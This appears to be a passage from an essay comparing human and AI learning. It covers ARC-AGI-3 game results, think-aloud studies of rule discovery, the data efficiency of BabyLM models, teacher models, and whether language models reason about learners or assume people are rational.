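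Researchers also disagree about whether networks learn "impossible" languages as easily as real ones. These languages follow rules that no human language seems to use, such as forming a question by reversing the order of the words. A network that learned them as easily as English would have biases very unlike ours. Jeffrey Bowers and Jeff Mitchell read an earlier experiment as showing that only two such languages were harder to learn than English. Futrell and Mahowald, who took part in that experiment, reply that all of them were harder. They add that people may not be so different from networks, since volunteers in one study learned an impossible version of Italian about as well and as quickly as real Italian.

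This makes it plausible that a general learner can acquire grammar without built-in grammatical rules. But the learner may not have the same priors as people, and Futrell and Mahowald don't claim that it does. A network can also resemble a Bayesian learner in some ways but not others. For example, McCoy and Griffiths's network started with a distilled prior, but it still got worse at predicting new strings when it was trained for too long on the same examples.

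### Games without instructions

A test of fast learning has to use tasks that the learner hasn't met before. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 such games, of which only 25 are public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. The designers used only basic ideas about objects, space, simple physics and agents with goals, and avoided words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". Lake and colleagues wanted machines to start with much the same basic knowledge.

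The score for a level depends on how many actions the machine needed compared with people:

level score = (actions people needed / actions the machine needed)²

A machine that takes twice as many actions as people to finish a level scores 25% on it, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level scores zero. A machine that finishes in fewer actions than people gets a small, capped bonus.

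In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%. The models must have failed to finish almost all of the levels, rather than finished them slowly. The testers stopped a model once it had used five times as many actions as people typically needed, so any level it finished would have earned roughly 4% or more.

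Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two of them completed all its levels, so some of the people who tried a game may not have finished it.

Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in an adapted one. In the adapted setup, a version of Astra that reasoned for longer finished 96% of levels in fewer actions than the median person who completed them, and needed about half as many on average. The organisers had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could solve the games. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in an adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

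In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. In the adapted setup, it also keeps its private reasoning from earlier moves and summarises the conversation when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* similarly attributes the poor results of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the test discarding its reasoning and cutting off the oldest part of the conversation, so that the model struggled to learn.

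The adapted setup is the fairer comparison of how people and models learn, because people keep their thoughts between moves. The standard setup also tests whether a model can identify what is worth writing down, the ability that limited the chains of agents that passed notes to each other. Even in the standard setup, the rise from under 1% to 70% in eight months is far too large to be explained by settings alone.

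Some of the original gap may have had little to do with learning. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five of the public games with short strings of text instead of grids, keeping the logic as close as possible. People had needed fewer steps than the models on the originals, but they lost that advantage on the text versions, even against Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models that had scored under 1%. This suggests the models' trouble was partly with seeing and spatial reasoning. The text versions matched the originals only roughly, because some of the original puzzles are spatial by nature.

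### How people and models worked out the rules

Two learners can finish a game in the same number of moves but learn it differently. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) paid people to think aloud while they played the 25 public games. They compared 144 successful playthroughs by 64 people with 119 by language models, which had extra software to help them remember, build models of the game and plan.

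| What the researchers measured | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Rules understood before the player had seen them work | 4.0% | 7.3–11.3% |
| Playthroughs with an analogy to something outside the game | 25.7% | 21.8% |
| Playthroughs with a rule described only roughly | 50.0% | 14.3% |
| Information-seeking actions that tested a hypothesis | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| Information-seeking actions without any hypothesis | 40.6% | 10.7% |
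| Average actions between first seeing a rule work and understanding it | 90.8 | 24.4 |

The people and the models both relied on prior knowledge. One person thought an object was a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games and dropped the idea when it didn't work. The models recognised one game as a version of peg solitaire and another as Lights Out, although the designers had tried to avoid similarities with existing games.

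People and models differed most clearly in how exactly they described the rules. One person said that an enemy followed the player's path, and she or he planned to lead it on a detour without working out how far behind it was. A model playing the same game listed the five rows that an enemy patrolled and noted that a round trip took eight moves. A rough description was enough for the person's plan. It might also be the only option in a world too complicated to describe exactly, which is why Liu and colleagues want future tests to include such worlds.

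Several of these differences may be smaller than they look. The people had instructions to explain themselves in detail rather than to play fast, and someone who understands a rule may not mention it for a while. Models write their conclusions down, which could also explain why the researchers counted 593 false beliefs among the models and 15 among the people. Another 35.5% of the models' information-seeking actions had mixed purposes, so the share without any hypothesis isn't quite comparable. The comparison covers only successful attempts at the easier public games, so it can't show how people and models differ when they fail.

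These results show that the models can now work out the rules of a small, unfamiliar world about as quickly as people, or faster. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed goals and always respond to the same action in the same way, unlike much of real life.

### How much data it takes

The results look very different if one counts everything a learner has seen beforehand. The Stanford psychologist Michael Frank told MIT Technology Review in August 2026 that toddlers begin to produce sentences after hearing about 10 to 30 million words. *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him on how an early language model compares: "If you train GPT-2 on 30 million words, you get a nonsense generator". In an interview with Stanford Engineering, Frank said the 2020 model GPT-3 was trained on 500 billion words. That is over 30,000 times the roughly 15 million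 words a 16-month-old has heard. A person learning at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years to learn a language, according to Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language*.

These ratios are not a fair comparison. Children can see what people are talking about, try things out and ask for what they want, and they start with whatever they have inherited through evolution. A language model gets mostly text and starts with connection strengths set at random. It also learns a great deal of law, chemistry and computer code that no toddler knows.

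The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition, makes the comparison fairer by limiting models to 100 million words of training data, or 10 million in a smaller division. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* describes these amounts as closer to what a child hears by age 13. In 2025, the most popular approach was to control the order of the training material, for example by starting with easier text. But *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that changes to the networks or their training objectives worked better.

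Models trained on this much text can learn a lot of grammar without learning to hold a conversation. When researchers asked one what it liked to do in summer, its reply included "Look, I'm getting so angry."

The competition's organisers had hoped to test the models by putting instructions in the prompt, but the models had seen too little text to learn reliably from a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier research in which the internal mechanism for this kind of learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The large models that master a new game in a few hundred moves may therefore owe their speed to the enormous amount of text they saw first. In this they resemble the smaller networks that meta-learning prepared for new tasks, and also a person who comes to Frostbite after years of experience, though the person needed far less experience to reach that point.

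### A teacher for a small model

Children also have parents who correct them and adjust their speech, so giving a model a teacher might help close the gap. The 2025 competition added a division in which a larger model could give the small one feedback. Scores there were generally lower than in the ordinary 100-million-word division, although one method based on reinforcement learning beat the organisers' own method.

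Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied such a teacher in more detail in *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*. The "zone of proximal development" is the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for what a learner can do with help but not yet alone. A small model trained on 100 million words continued telephone conversations, and a larger model, Llama 3.1, rewrote each reply to make it more coherent. The researchers then trained the small model to prefer the rewritten replies. Over five rounds, its accuracy at picking the grammatical sentence from a pair rose from about 70% to 76%, where guessing would give 50%.

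In the second experiment, a different teacher spoke at a controlled level of difficulty. It either began with the vocabulary of an elementary language course and worked up to that of a near-native speaker, or went in the opposite order. After all five stages, the model's accuracy was 75.2% with the easy material first and 75.3% with the hard material first.

Salhan and colleagues conclude that adapting the teacher's level added little. But their teacher followed a fixed timetable and never checked what the pupil could already do, whereas the five-year-olds with the musical buttons took the learner's knowledge into account. The experiment is better evidence about the order of material than about responsive teaching. Human judges also found the best small model's replies grammatical but badly worded and incoherent. They had the same complaints about Llama's side of the conversations, so the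 small model may not have had much to learn from.

### Watching, acting and choosing between them

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik argue that children and machines differ in how they learn as well as in how much data they need. A toddler with a new toy can switch without help between trying things at random, copying a playmate and following a parent's instructions. Engineers choose a model's data and learning methods, and the order in which it uses them. Once the model is in use, its connections stop changing.

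They propose a machine with three parts:

- System A learns by observation. It predicts what it will see or hear next, which works well with large amounts of data. But it has no way to decide which data it needs, and it has difficulty telling causes from coincidences.
- System B learns by acting and seeing what happens. It can find solutions that nobody has shown it, but it may need a huge number of attempts, and someone has to specify the reward.
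- System M is the controller. It decides what the other two should learn from and when to switch between them.

System A can make System B's task easier by learning to summarise a picture as a few objects, so that System B can experiment with those instead of thousands of pixels. Ndousse and colleagues' agents combined the two in a simple way, since they learned to copy experts only when they also had to predict what they would see. Ying and colleagues' model of a treasure hunter does a small part of System M's work, because it decides at each step whether to watch someone or act.

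Dupoux and colleagues suggest imitating evolution instead of designing the controller by hand. In an inner process, a machine would learn during its lifetime. An outer process would adjust the machine's starting state and controller so that later machines learn better. The human-like assumptions would then come from the outer process, as a prior does in meta-learning.

This is a research plan and doesn't present a working system. Its claim that models learn essentially nothing after deployment also needs a qualification. GPT-6 Astra's connections didn't change while it played ARC-AGI-3, but it learned the rules of each game by using its record of what had happened. Such a model lacks a way to make that learning last, a weakness that an hour-long game can't reveal. A child who has worked out a toy on Monday still knows how it works on Friday, while the model has to reread its notes or start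 over.

### Whether models only pass on what people know

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley who studies how children explore, thinks language models are cultural technologies, like writing, printing and libraries, which let people use what other people have found out. On this view, we shouldn't compare the models with learners at all, so it makes little sense to ask whether one is as clever as a child.

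Gopnik explains the view with old stories. The John Templeton Foundation quotes Gopnik on the idea of AI as a golem, a clay figure that comes to life and gets out of control: "I think that's not the correct story". Gopnik prefers stone soup, in which travellers promise villagers a soup made from only a stone, and the villagers make it delicious by adding their own vegetables and meat. The algorithm is the stone, and the ingredients are the text people have written and the answers they have rated. The Humanist Review's *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026) adds a third story, about a digital child.

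ARC-AGI-3 is the most obvious reply to Gopnik. GPT-6 Astra could not have found the rules of the private games in any library, because they weren't in any text. It had to try actions, see what happened and revise its ideas, which is what Gopnik values in children. Someone who agrees with Gopnik could answer that the models relied on games they had read about, such as peg solitaire. But people also relied on games they knew, such as Mario, and no one concludes from this that they weren't learning.

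Gopnik's view also separates culture from learning more sharply than the evidence about people supports. If Heyes is right, culture gives children much of their ability to learn from others. The players in Tessler and colleagues' study relied on advice from earlier players and also improved on it, so people can owe most of their knowledge to others and still find out something new.

The view still explains well where a language model's knowledge comes from and why the models need so much text. It may also be right about curiosity. A child picks up a toy without being asked, whereas the game-playing models explored because someone had told them to win. In the think-aloud study, people were also more likely than the models to try something just to see what it did. This is weak evidence at most, because the people had a goal too.

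### Whether models reason about the person they are teaching

None of this shows whether a model can reason about another mind, as children do with their teachers. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested this by making language models the teachers. In the task, one-way paths connect points on a map, and each point is worth some reward. A learner travels from top to bottom, collecting as much reward as it can, but knows only some of the paths. The model sees the whole map and the learner's route, and may reveal one path.

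Suppose the learner takes a route past rewards of 1, 9 and 9, for a total of 19. Another route has rewards of 6, 7 and 8, for a total of 21. The learner would have taken the better route if it had known all three of its paths, so it must be missing at least one. A teacher who uses a rule of thumb, such as revealing the path between the two largest neighbouring rewards, would point to the one between the 9s, which the learner has just used. The ideal teacher instead chooses the path x with the highest

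U(x) = Σ P(K | route) × (value with K and x − value with K)

Here K is a possible set of paths that the learner knows, and "value" means the best total the learner can reach with that knowledge. The teacher infers P(K | route) by inverse planning. In the example, the learner is missing at least one of the three paths, which leaves seven possible combinations. If these are equally likely, revealing one of the three paths helps only when it is the only one missing, so it is worth 1/7 × 2, or about 0.29 points on average. Revealing the path between the 9s is worth nothing.

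Each model taught 40 learners per run, usually in 30 to 40 runs, and received no feedback on how the learners did. Most models came close to the ideal teacher, and its formula described their choices better than rules of thumb did. The maps that were hard for people were also hard for seven models, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.89. GPT-3.5 and Llama 4 Maverick showed no reliable correlation with people on this measure. People fell into two groups, one that reasoned about the learner and another that relied on rules of thumb. Most models taught more like the first group, who were the better teachers, than like people in general.

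The researchers then tried a method that had helped people. Before teaching, the teacher marked three paths that the learner probably didn't know. People who practised this way taught better afterwards, even without the extra step. The models marked sensible paths, but doing so didn't reliably improve their teaching and sometimes made it worse. The models may have had little room to improve if they were already working out what the learner didn't know, but that wouldn't explain why some got worse. Harootonian and colleagues take the result as a warning that a model can follow a teaching prompt without teaching better.

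A good fit to the formula shows that a model's choices depend on what the learner probably knows, but not how the model arrives at them. The instructions also made the task unusually clear by explaining that the learner wanted points and was doing its best to get them. With a real user, the model may have to infer the goal as well, and people don't always do their best.

### How rational models take people to be

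*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really Are* (2024), by Ryan Liu, Jiayi Geng and colleagues, suggests that language models misjudge how people make decisions. The researchers had models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, predict people's choices between gambles and compared the predictions with a large collection of real choices. The models predicted that people would follow expected value more closely than they do.

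Suppose someone can have $50 for certain or a 50% chance of $110. The gamble is worth $55 on average, but many people would take the $50. A machine that is built to assume everyone maximises expected value will predict that the person gambles. When they take the $50 instead, it might infer that they don't care much about money. The same misspecified model of human choice causes problems for robots that learn from demonstrations.

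Less expectedly, when the researchers asked the models to infer a person's preferences from their choices, the answers agreed closely with people's, because people also tend to assume that others act rationally. So the models had learned how people interpret each other, which isn't the same as learning how people behave. A machine with human-like social reasoning would also make the mistake of assuming that people act rationally, and making it more human-like wouldn't help. The models in the study are now more than two years old, and newer ones may predict people better.

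Evidence about whether a model can tell what its own user wants is still mostly indirect. The teaching task measures inferences about knowledge, and the gambles measure assumptions about rationality. Suh and colleagues tested this more directly by having people compare assistants, and found that assistants did better after practising with simulated users who wrote like real ones. The success of the game-playing models doesn't show that a model can infer what its user wants, because every player of an ARC-AGI-3 game has the same goal and the level ends when they reach it. A user may want something that most people wouldn't, and may never mention that the model got it wrong.
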